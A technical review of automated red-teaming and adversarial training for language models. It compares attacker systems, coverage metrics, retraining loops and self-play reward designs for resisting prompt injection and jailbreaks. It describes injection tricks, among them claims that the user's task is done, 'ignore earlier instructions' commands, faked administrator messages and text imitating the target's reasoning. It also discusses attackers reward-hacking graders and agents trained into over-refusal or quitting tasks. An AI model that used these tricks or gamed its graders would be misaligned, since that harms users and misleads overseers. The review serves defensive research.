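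AutoPI has a built-in advantage because it writes its injections from the same list of techniques used to score coverage. To limit this, Damianakis and Psounis labeled every attacker's successes by one procedure. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each text without information about which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted if two of them agreed. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so they compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. On these samples, the full version of AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and the curriculum-trained attacker 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

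Embedding distance and the Vendi score don't use the list. On these measures, the full version of AutoPI roughly matched PIMiner with one embedding model and fell behind it with another. After Damianakis and Psounis removed the scenarios that the standard injection could already break, AutoPI led with both embedding models. So its attacks are probably more varied than its rivals', but by less than the headline counts suggest.

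Even when annotators agree, the labels show only that a technique is present in a successful injection, not that it made the injection work. A long injection can be labeled with techniques that contributed nothing. The rival attackers' successful injections carry five or six sub-technique labels each, compared with about two for the injections AutoPI writes in its sweep. Removing one technique at a time and rerunning the attack would show which ones mattered, but it would take many more queries.

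Against a robust target, the counts are very small. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the full version of AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 9 techniques, while the curriculum-trained attacker broke 5 and covered 7, so one more success could change the ranking.

Other developers seem to be moving in the same direction. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards its attacker for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

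### The failures that nobody has found

Coverage of 31 out of 34 is nearly complete only for the techniques that somebody has already described. No measure gives the number of unknown ways a target can fail, so none gives the share of all possible failures that a set of attacks has found.

Even for listed techniques, the lack of a success is weak evidence that the target resists them. The full version of AutoPI never succeeded with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, but at least one rival attacker succeeded with each. Together, the attackers made all 34 techniques work against Qwen3.6-35B, although none did so alone. AutoPI also stops at its first success, so it may never try techniques late in the order on a scenario that an earlier one has broken.

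The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the approximate chance that an attacker's next success will use a new technique. Suppose an attacker has 100 successes, each using one technique, and five of the techniques appear only once. The chance that the next success uses a new technique is then about 5 in 100. A builder can use this estimate to decide whether to run the same attacker for longer, but not to predict what a different attacker would find. If all 100 successes used the same technique, the estimate would be zero, however many other weaknesses the target had.

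## Retraining the target on the attacks found

A developer with a varied set of working attacks can train the target to handle them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Published methods differ in detail, but the procedure generally has five steps.

1. Collect the attacks that worked, after checking for false wins. If a harmless question gets into the set because the grader misjudged the answer, the target learns to refuse that question.
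2. Remove most of the near-copies. Suppose 5,000 attacks use eleven techniques, one of them 4,500 times and the other ten 50 times each. A target trained on all of them gets 90% of its examples from one trick. A limit of 50 attacks per technique leaves 550, and the common trick supplies only 9%. It is still worth keeping several wordings of each technique, because a target trained on a single wording may learn only to recognize that wording.
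3. Write the response that the target should have given. For a jailbreak, this is a refusal or a safe partial answer. For a prompt injection, it is the user's task, completed as if the injected instruction were not there.
4. Fine-tune the target.
5. Attack the new version, with an attacker that trains against it.

The simplest way to fine-tune is to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,z)}\log p_\phi(z\mid x),$$

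the log-probability that the target gives the desired response $z$ to each attack $x$. Some developers use reinforcement learning instead. The target attempts tasks that contain attacks, and a grader rewards good outcomes, so nobody has to write the responses in advance.

### How patching moves the reward

Whether the fifth step finds anything new depends on the attacker's reward. In the earlier example of four invented prompts, a patch that cut D's success rate from 60% to 2% made C the best option under a response reward but left the prompt-form reward unchanged. The formula for the ideal attacker under a KL penalty shows how far the attacks would shift. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to write all four prompts, these are the shares of attempts that would go to each:

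| Prompt | Response reward, before the patch | Response reward, after the patch | Prompt-form reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 5% | 62% |
| B | 0.3% | 5% | 38% |
| C | 5% | 85% | 0.3% |
| D | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The attacker with the prompt-form reward keeps writing the alarming prompts A and B, which almost never work. Each time the developer repeated the loop, they would collect the same attacks and leave C unpatched.

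Real attackers with a response reward don't move from D to C this neatly. An attacker that has collapsed onto D may write C so rarely that it never receives the reward for it. Training on D can also improve or worsen the target's responses to the other prompts.

### MART

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the loop for four rounds at Meta. The attacker and target both started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and the attacker was first trained on about 1,700 adversarial prompts from a hand-built collection.

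In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. New prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker, which learns to generate them from the earlier prompts they were based on. Answers that score well on both safety and helpfulness become training data for the target.

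The helpfulness score keeps out bare refusals. In one example, the target objected to a stereotype and declined to help. That answer scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it failed the selection. In another, a user asked what people who want to skip taxes would ask an accountant. The target replied that skipping taxes is illegal, then listed questions about saving tax legally. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and passed.

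Because the target learns only from its own good answers, a successful attack may add nothing to its training. In the middle rounds, the target gave one answer per prompt and learned from similar attacks that it had happened to handle well. To get more good answers in the first round, Ge and colleagues also generated answers with a safety instruction placed before the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept a good one if there was any.

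These were the shares of unsafe answers according to the safety reward model:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the hand-built collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set of adversarial prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

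Between the first and second rounds, the target became safer on both fixed test sets, but the attacker's new prompts worked slightly more often, so the attacker was adapting to the retraining. By the fourth round, only about a tenth of its prompts worked. Ge and colleagues stopped there because they would have had too little training data for another round. They suggested adding other attack methods or human testers.

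They also tried GCG's optimized strings as attacks. These drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after one round of fine-tuning. The strings are easy to recognize because they are ungrammatical and always come at the end of the request, and training on them did little to make the model safer on ordinary prompts.

The reward model's scores imply an 85% drop in unsafe answers to the held-out prompts, while human annotators found a drop of just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Since the same reward model had selected the training data, the target may have learned to exploit its mistakes. But the reward model also flagged only about half as many unsafe answers as the annotators did from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Ge and colleagues had not trained on its scores. The disagreement could therefore come from ordinary grading errors. In either case, the human figure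 is safer to rely on.

*MTSA* (2025) later applied multi-round red-teaming to conversations of several turns.

### Active Attacks

MART's attacker builds on its earlier successes in every round, which may keep its new prompts close to ones that have already worked. In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues instead restart the attacker each time they retrain the target. The main version uses a GFlowNet, an attacker that writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward.

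1. The attacker trains against the current target. Every prompt that scores above a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
2. At fixed intervals, the target receives each collected prompt with an instruction to refuse it. The target then trains on the resulting refusals, this time without the instruction.
3. The attacker returns to its original parameters and loses its store of recent attempts.
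4. Training resumes against the patched target.

Retraining the target removes the reward for the old attacks, and restarting the attacker keeps it from still producing them out of earlier training. Early rounds fix the easiest weaknesses, so later attackers have to look for harder ones. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds, the default number. This retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or about 6%.

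The patched versions serve mainly to redirect the attacker. The final target trains on 1,024 new prompts written by an attacker that has learned to imitate the prompts collected in all the rounds.

Yun and colleagues compared this with five other sources of attacks on four targets of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took 1,024 fine-tuning prompts from each source and tested every fine-tuned target on attacks from all six. The *defense rate* is the share of attacks for which the classifier Llama-Guard-2 did not label the target's response harmful. The last two columns of the table are averages of the published results for the individual sources.

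| Source of the training attacks | Attacks from all six sources | Attacks from the four response-rewarded sources | The same, without the source's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.6% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Attacker given examples of known prompts | 52.3% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on known prompts | 55.8% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
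| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 82.9% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 86.7% | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Two things inflate every average in the first column. First, the untrained targets already blocked about 98% of the attacks from the two imitating attackers. This also helps explain why those attacks were poor training data, since they taught the target to refuse requests it mostly handled already. Second, each target's test included attacks from the source it had trained on.

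Removing both distortions widens the gaps but leaves the order unchanged. Training on response-rewarded attacks still protects at least about twice as well as training on imitations, and Active Attacks is still well ahead. The comparison in the last column is slightly uneven because each response-rewarded method is tested on a different set of three sources. The test attacks were also fixed in advance, so the 99.7% does not estimate how well the final target would resist a new attacker trained against it.

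The headline result, an improvement of more than 400 times in "cross-attack success rates", is misleading. Against the smallest target, 31.28% of the attacks from Active Attacks succeeded after the target had trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks. In the reverse test, 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded on a target trained with Active Attacks. The headline figure is the ratio of these two rates, which compares different attackers against different targets rather than measuring an improvement in one success rate.

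The ratio is also unstable. With 1,024 test prompts in each of three runs, 0.07% is about two successes, and one more would have lowered the ratio to about 320. The same calculation gives about 40 for Gemma and 120 for Mistral, and it is undefined for Llama, where the GFlowNet had no successes. The more stable finding is that 24% to 31% of the attacks from Active Attacks got past targets trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, while almost none of the GFlowNet's attacks got past targets trained on those from Active Attacks.

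Yun and colleagues also used prompts found by attacking the 1.5-billion-parameter target to fine-tune nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. All nine then blocked at least 97% of the test attacks. When fine-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts instead, they blocked between 56% and nearly 100%. A developer may therefore be able to find attacks on a small model and use them to protect a larger one, at least against simple harmful questions like these.

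### When more attacks gave a weaker defense

A larger set of attacks may not cover more techniques. In a November 2026 study that introduced a system called PIPETTE, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, the three universities behind RETA, tested how this affects a retrained agent. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the main comparison, in which PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks.

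| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken, out of 560 | 385 | 187 |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, by the most successful of the three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks and collected two-thirds more attacks, but the model trained on them did worse. The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks already broke them on the original model, so both attack success rates are probably higher than on ordinary tasks.

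The gap is 20 percentage points. If the two results came from independent samples, its 95% interval would be

$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}=0.20\pm0.21,$$

or from about −1 to 41 points, which just includes no difference.

Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures they share. If all 11 failures of the RL-Hammer version were among the other version's 19, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they shared none, chance would do so about 20% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, or for the choice of the worst of three attacks for each model.

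The larger set produced the weaker model in three of the researchers' four set-ups. This is modest support, because four tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads 31% of the time. The study is much stronger evidence that more attacks don't always help than that RL-Hammer's attacks make better training data.

The researchers suggest that both attackers kept reusing tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers have mechanisms to keep attacks varied, but these respond to differences in wording. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early in training, which would mean that the later attacks were mostly copies.

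Repetition in both sets does not by itself explain why PISmith's did worse, because the sets differed in size, tasks and techniques at once. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on equally large sets that differ only in how many techniques they contain. Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study close to this design, in which training on a wider range of attack skills improved robustness to unseen attacks even though the training set stayed the same size. They also cite He and colleagues, who found that the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after they added RL-Hammer's attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a target's training data. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a target on AutoPI's attacks, which would suit such an experiment because they already carry technique labels.

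PIPETTE sorts successful injections by technique and gives the attacker extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique it has not found before. The attacker gets no bonus for a failed attack, however unusual. The researchers then train the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request.

On AgentDojo, standard injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded more often, on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks (10%) against the three models tested. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 24%. The results also can't show how much the new reward contributed, because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the behavior it teaches the agent.

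### Old attacks, new attacks and forgetting

A model can pass tests on the attacks it trained on and still have gaps next to them. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to resist injections in documents that it retrieves, and reports how often attacks succeeded before and after:

| Attacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| New paraphrases of the templates | 62.7% | 10.0% |
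| Attacks that escalate within the retrieved documents | 68.8% | 18.1% |
| Attacks aimed at the behavior the model learned | 70.0% | 23.8% |

The training helped on every set, but less as the attacks moved away from the templates.

Training a model against one attack sometimes makes it more vulnerable to a related one. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes training the model to recognize injections in tool call results. Early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A training set needs examples from each place an attack can appear, along with ordinary instructions that the model should still follow.

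Each new round of training can also weaken what the target learned in earlier rounds. Yun and colleagues guard against this by training the final target on attacks from all rounds. MART's target was trained only on the current round's prompts, but its failure rate on both fixed test sets fell every time, so there was no obvious forgetting over four rounds. MART may have been less prone to forgetting because each round's prompts imitated the previous round's. A developer can check for forgetting by keeping a sample of attacks from every round and rerunning them after each patch.

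Retraining can also weaken the target's ordinary skills. MART's helpfulness score fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. Ge and colleagues accepted this rather than add more ordinary conversations to the training data, though they note that the developers of Llama 2-Chat used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data. They instead relied on strict selection of the answers used for training. Loosening the thresholds to admit more answers did not reliably improve the target, and the best results came from moderately strict minimum scores of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness.

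### The response the target learns

Active Attacks trains the target to refuse every prompt in the collection, including any collected by mistake. One printed example asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, and the target answered with ordinary medical information. The classifier put this prompt in its category for specialized advice, and a target trained on it would learn to refuse a reasonable medical question.

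The defense rate can't reveal over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. Yun and colleagues tested general ability on one fine-tuned target, and its scores rose slightly on five of six benchmarks and fell slightly on the sixth. But these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, and they contain few of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that would expose over-refusal. MART's helpfulness requirement addresses the problem more directly, because a flat refusal doesn't qualify as training data.

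Refusing is usually the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user has asked for something legitimate. He and colleagues argue that many defenses also mistakenly teach the agent to judge whether a piece of text looks like an injection. The attacker controls that text and can reword it. In one of their examples, the attacker rewrote a command as an account of past events that contained no commands, so it did not resemble the injections that the defense had trained on.

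RETA trains the agent to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task, because that task stays the same however the attacker words the injection. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting agents, averaging 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models tested. As with PIPETTE, the attacks used in training changed along with the response, so these low rates cannot be attributed to the reasoning step alone.

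### Agents that quit the task

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to abandon its task as soon as it suspects an injection. Suppose an agent that keeps working on tasks containing injections gets hijacked 10% of the time, finishes the user's task safely 60% of the time, and does neither the other 30%. If the reward is 1 whenever the injection fails, the agent gets an average reward of 0.9 by continuing and 1 by quitting, so training favors quitting. If the reward also requires the agent to finish the user's task, continuing gets an average of 0.6 and quitting gets 0, so training favors continuing.

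RETA uses a joint reward of this kind, and He and colleagues report three rates: how often the injection succeeds, how often the agent finishes the user's task despite an injection, and how often it finishes tasks that contain no injection. An agent that quits whenever it reads something suspicious would resist injections very well but do badly at finishing the tasks that contain them. If it also mistook ordinary documents for attacks, it would finish fewer of the tasks without injections too.

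Training with PIPETTE doesn't seem to have made the agents more likely to give up on clean tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of them, compared with 61.86% for the original. Those percentages match 63 and 60 tasks out of 97, the number of clean tasks in RETA's test, so the difference is too small to count as an improvement.

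## Training attacker and target together

When a developer retrains in rounds, only one model is trained at a time, so the attacker may repeat a trick thousands of times before the target can learn from it. Self-play trains both models at once, each against the current version of the other. Each training step still consists of an attack, a response and a score, but it produces a separate reward for each model. A reinforcement learning update then makes the attacker's higher-scoring attacks and the target's higher-scoring responses more likely.

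The next training step starts with the updated attacker and target. An attack that works earns less reward as the target learns to handle it, so the attacker has to look for another.

When training proceeds in rounds, the developer often writes or selects a good response to each attack for the target to learn from. In self-play, the target learns from the scores of its own responses, so the developer doesn't have to supply good ones. But self-play has no pause for someone to check for attacks wrongly scored as successful, so a grading mistake directly affects the training of both models.

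Some systems fall between the two. They freeze one model for a block of steps while the other trains, then swap the roles. Each model resumes from where it stopped, and the target still learns from rewards.

### Why opposite rewards can teach the target to refuse

The simplest game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses:

$$R_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the response is safe}\\-1&\text{if it is harmful}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{attacker}}=-R_{\text{target}} .$$

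If every goal is harmful, a target that refuses everything earns the maximum reward of +1 each time. The attacker then gets −1 whatever it writes, so all its advantages are zero and it stops learning too. Training has then converged on a chatbot that is useless because it also refuses harmless requests.

The usual remedy is to mix in harmless goals and add a second term for refusals. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use such a reward in their system Self-RedTeam. Apart from terms for format and faithfulness, it has the form

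$$R_{\text{target}}=a\,H+b\,F .$$

$H$ is +1 for a safe response and −1 for a harmful one. $F$ is +1 if the target refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and −1 if it does the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of their sum, so it can also raise its reward by making the target refuse a harmless request.

The weights $a$ and $b$ determine how cautious the target becomes. Suppose it can't tell whether a prompt is harmful and puts the probability at $q$. Suppose also that answering a harmful prompt always produces a harmful response. The expected rewards are

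$$\text{refuse: } a+b(2q-1),\qquad \text{answer: } (a+b)(1-2q),$$

and refusing pays better whenever

$$q>\frac{b}{a+2b}.$$

Without the refusal term ($b=0$), the threshold is zero, so the target should refuse if there is any chance of harm. With equal weights, it should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds one in three. However large $b$ becomes, the threshold stays below one half.

Harmless goals help only if some of them look dangerous, because otherwise the target can learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a target on plain harmful prompts, without an attacker. It answered 99.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are short and only sound unsafe, but just 49.6% of harmless prompts that imitate the structure of a jailbreak. With the full system, in which the attacker also disguises harmless goals, the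 target answered 94.5% of the XSTest questions and 96.8% of the jailbreak-like prompts.

Tan and colleagues instead change how the responses are ranked. In TriPlay-RL, an unsafe response earns the target −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe response with useful guidance +1. If the target answers a harmful request with safe advice that the grader doesn't count as a refusal, Self-RedTeam with $a=b=1$ would give that response 0 and a plain refusal 2, while TriPlay-RL would score the advice higher. For agents, rewarding completion of the user's task counters the incentive to refuse, as in RETA's joint reward.

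*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of opposite rewards. If an attack makes the target produce gibberish, the target has neither helped nor safely declined, so the attacker wins. This win is too easy to teach either side much. In the paper's system, AdvGame, the target is meant to comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker's criteria are swapped, so it is rewarded when the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker gains nothing from causing it. The argument is persuasive, but the main ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) do not isolate the effect of the swap.

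### Five designs

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and target, with different instructions for each role. It starts from equal numbers of harmful and harmless goals. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the target unchanged. In each role, the model generates hidden reasoning before writing the text that the other role receives.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use a single model, in a system called Safety Self-Play. A judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full help with the harmful goal). If the score is $S$, the rewards are

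$$R_{\text{attacker}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad R_{\text{target}}=\frac{5-S}{4}.$$

The attacker's and target's rewards always add up to 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Because the training goals are all harmful, the system has no built-in protection against the target refusing every request.

AdvGame trains the attacker and target at the same time, as two separate models. Its judge compares two responses, or two attacks with their responses, and picks the better one instead of giving scores. MAGIC also uses two models but trains them in turn. Its attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to write attacks. TriPlay-RL trains three models in turn, the third being the grader.

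| System | Models | What earns the attacker a reward | Zero-sum? | Terms that depend on the attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, in both roles | A harmful response, or the wrong choice between refusing and answering | Yes, apart from format and faithfulness terms | Format; whether a classifier gives the attack the same label, harmful or harmless, as the goal |
| AdvGame | Two, trained together | More compliance with a harmful goal, or more deflection of a harmless one, than a rival attack | No | Whether the attack keeps the goal's meaning (if not, it can't beat one that does) |
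| Safety Self-Play | One, in both roles | A high harm score | Yes | None |
| TriPlay-RL | Three, trained in turn | Failures across several targets | No | Whether the attack keeps the goal's meaning; a penalty for resembling earlier successes |
| MAGIC | Two, trained in turn | A harmful response, or the wrong choice between refusing and answering | Yes, apart from a format term | Format |

Self-RedTeam's faithfulness term gives the attacker a bonus when the goal is harmful and the classifier also labels the rewritten prompt harmful. This keeps the attacker from drifting to an easier topic, but it also denies the bonus to a prompt disguised well enough to fool the classifier. In the earlier example of four invented prompts, D worked best, but the attacker would lose the bonus for writing it because it looked harmless. AdvGame and TriPlay-RL have a judge compare the meaning of the attack with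 that of the goal, which is closer to what the builder wants.

Leaving out such a term also causes problems. In MAGIC, whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the original goal, not on the attack. Suppose the goal is harmful and both weights are 1. If the target refuses, the attacker gets −2, leaving format aside. If the attacker drops the harmful part and the target answers the innocent question, both get 0, so the attacker gains 2 points by abandoning its goal. Worse, the target would have earned 2 by refusing the innocent question, so training pushes it towards over-refusal. MAGIC's good results on harmless prompts suggest that this did not happen often.

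Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker and target should share a model. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked can't be a safe target. Wen, He and colleagues add that opposite objectives pull the same parameters in different directions. But when Wang and colleagues used separate models, every attack they tested succeeded more often on all four base models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of the search method TAP rose from 1.4% to 6.3%. AdvGame and MAGIC report safer targets than Self-RedTeam, but they differ from it in too many other ways for that comparison to settle the question.

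### What training the attacker adds

The papers on three of the systems compare a target trained against a learning attacker with one trained against a frozen attacker or a fixed set of prompts. All three used Qwen2.5-7B as the target and tested it on disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. They used different judges, so the failure rates are comparable only within each system.

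In AdvGame, the target failed on 8.5% of the prompts after training against a learning attacker, compared with 16.6% when the attacker had learned only to produce the right format. In Self-RedTeam, the target failed on 48.9% with self-play and 56.6% with fixed prompts. The learning attacker gave the worse result in MAGIC, where the target failed on 19.8%, compared with 12.7% for the frozen attacker.

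In both MAGIC and Self-RedTeam, the version of the target that failed less often on harmful prompts also answered fewer disguised harmless prompts, so neither version is clearly better. MAGIC's target answered 96.8% of the disguised harmless prompts after training with the learning attacker and 91.6% after training with the frozen one. Self-RedTeam's target answered 97.9% after self-play and 99.2% after training on fixed prompts.

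Other design choices affected the target's failure rate more than the attacker's training did. When the AdvGame judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, the failure rate rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which separate scores seem to make easier. They normally generate attacks and responses with a running average of each model's recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. When they used only the newest versions, the failure rate rose to 49.5%.

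The evidence on attack variety is more consistent. Liu, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort attacks into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen target used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The attacker with the frozen target also drifted from its goals, and only about 60% of its rewritten prompts still matched the original label.

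Tan and colleagues separated the effect of the changing opponent from that of an explicit penalty for repetition. On a scale where higher means more varied, the attacker scored 0.004 with neither, 0.156 with the penalty alone, 0.514 with the changing opponent alone and 0.588 with both. The changing opponent increased variety far more than the penalty did, even though the penalty had the unfair advantage of using the same similarity measures as the score. The attacker with neither succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak Nemotron model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. With both, its success rate fell to 85.4% against Nemotron and rose to 6.6% against Llama.

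Rewarding the target for complying with harmless goals doesn't always prevent over-refusal. AdvGame does this, but after training, its Llama-3.1-8B target answered only 69.9% of the disguised harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. It improved slightly on XSTest's questions, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so a builder who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

Training the two together can also make the target worse at ordinary conversation. After Self-RedTeam's reinforcement learning alone, a 14-billion-parameter target's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. Adding fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers raised the win rate to 38.1%, but failures on disguised harmful prompts rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, still well below the original 74.2%.

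### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play on a much larger scale and mostly to agents. Wallace and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. Draw a training environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of several targets.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and give the attacker a goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also gets some information that it needs for the task, such as the user's latest message.
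3. Let the attacker test drafts on the target and submit a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
4. Check that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. Insert the attack at the chosen place and let the target continue from there.
6. Calculate the rewards for that environment.
7. Update the attacker and the target.

The fourth step matters because an attacker with tools has many ways to cheat. It might rewrite the format of a search tool even though a real adversary could control only the text of one web page. Programs and language models together check that each attack stays within such limits. OpenAI's evidence that these checks work is qualitative.

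The rewards depend on the type of attack. For indirect injections, the attacker gets a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The target gets one if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If an attack only confuses the agent into abandoning its work, neither gets a reward, so the two rewards are not opposites. AdvGame's swapped criteria deal with gibberish in much the same way.

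For direct injections, code checks whether the target broke a developer's rule, for instance by revealing a PIN. The rewards in this setting are often symmetric. Even these exact checks produced false wins for the attacker. In one environment, the rules banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this one.

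For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the target to lower it, by refusing or by giving a safe answer. Two filters limit cheating. One rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and requests only a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This second filter depends only on the attack text, but it can only reject an attack and doesn't add to the attacker's score.

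GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI converted tasks from its ordinary training into attack environments, covering web browsing, email, calendars, coding and images. It also mixed in ordinary tasks so that the attacker would keep its general skills. The run used roughly as much compute as a production model's reinforcement learning and is the largest safety training run any developer has published. GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images than on text injections.

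Most of the findings about rewards and opponents come from experiments smaller than this run. In one, OpenAI trained a smaller GPT-5-series target on direct injections against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts, and a model that trained alongside the target. The target improved fastest and became most robust on held-out tests when the attacker trained with it. Wallace and colleagues show the curves for all three.

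When attackers and targets from different stages of training were paired, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, so they had not simply forgotten old tricks while learning new ones. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered. Early attacks included crude commands to ignore earlier instructions, while more elaborate ones, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, emerged later.

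Two other findings are described without data. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well against it but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy. In preliminary experiments with a single target, even self-play often collapsed into one strategy. Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL make the first finding more believable, since both found a similar collapse against fixed opponents.

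OpenAI's remedy was to train against many targets with different strengths. In an early run with nine frozen targets, the researchers replayed the attacks found against each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which shows that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. There is no matching result for an attacker trained against only one target, so the run doesn't show that having several targets caused this adaptation. TriPlay-RL made a more direct comparison, in which the attacker succeeded more often against all three test models after training on several targets than after training on one.

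As an attacker, GPT-Red did well outside its training environments. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and the untrained model made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept succeeding on the hard ones.

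GPT-Red also attacked an AI system that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real system to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

### Will the game settle down?

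Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior, the target responds safely to every prompt. If some prompt always drew an unsafe response, worth −1 to the target, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the target's average reward at equilibrium would be −1. But the target could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

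This proof relies entirely on the always-refusing target and doesn't show whether the equilibrium target is useful. It also covers only prompts that always get an unsafe response. A target that gives one unsafe response in twenty may still have a positive average. Wen, He and colleagues get a stronger guarantee from a stricter equilibrium, in which the target responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends. But the target isn't trained on prompts that it never receives. In both proofs, "safe" means safe according to the grader.

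Neither proof shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Suppose a small target model can guard against either of two tricks, but not both at once. The attacker uses the first trick until the target learns to resist it, then switches to the second. As the target learns to resist the second, it loses its resistance to the first, and the attacker switches back. This cycle repeats forever, and one of the tricks still works whenever the developer stops training.

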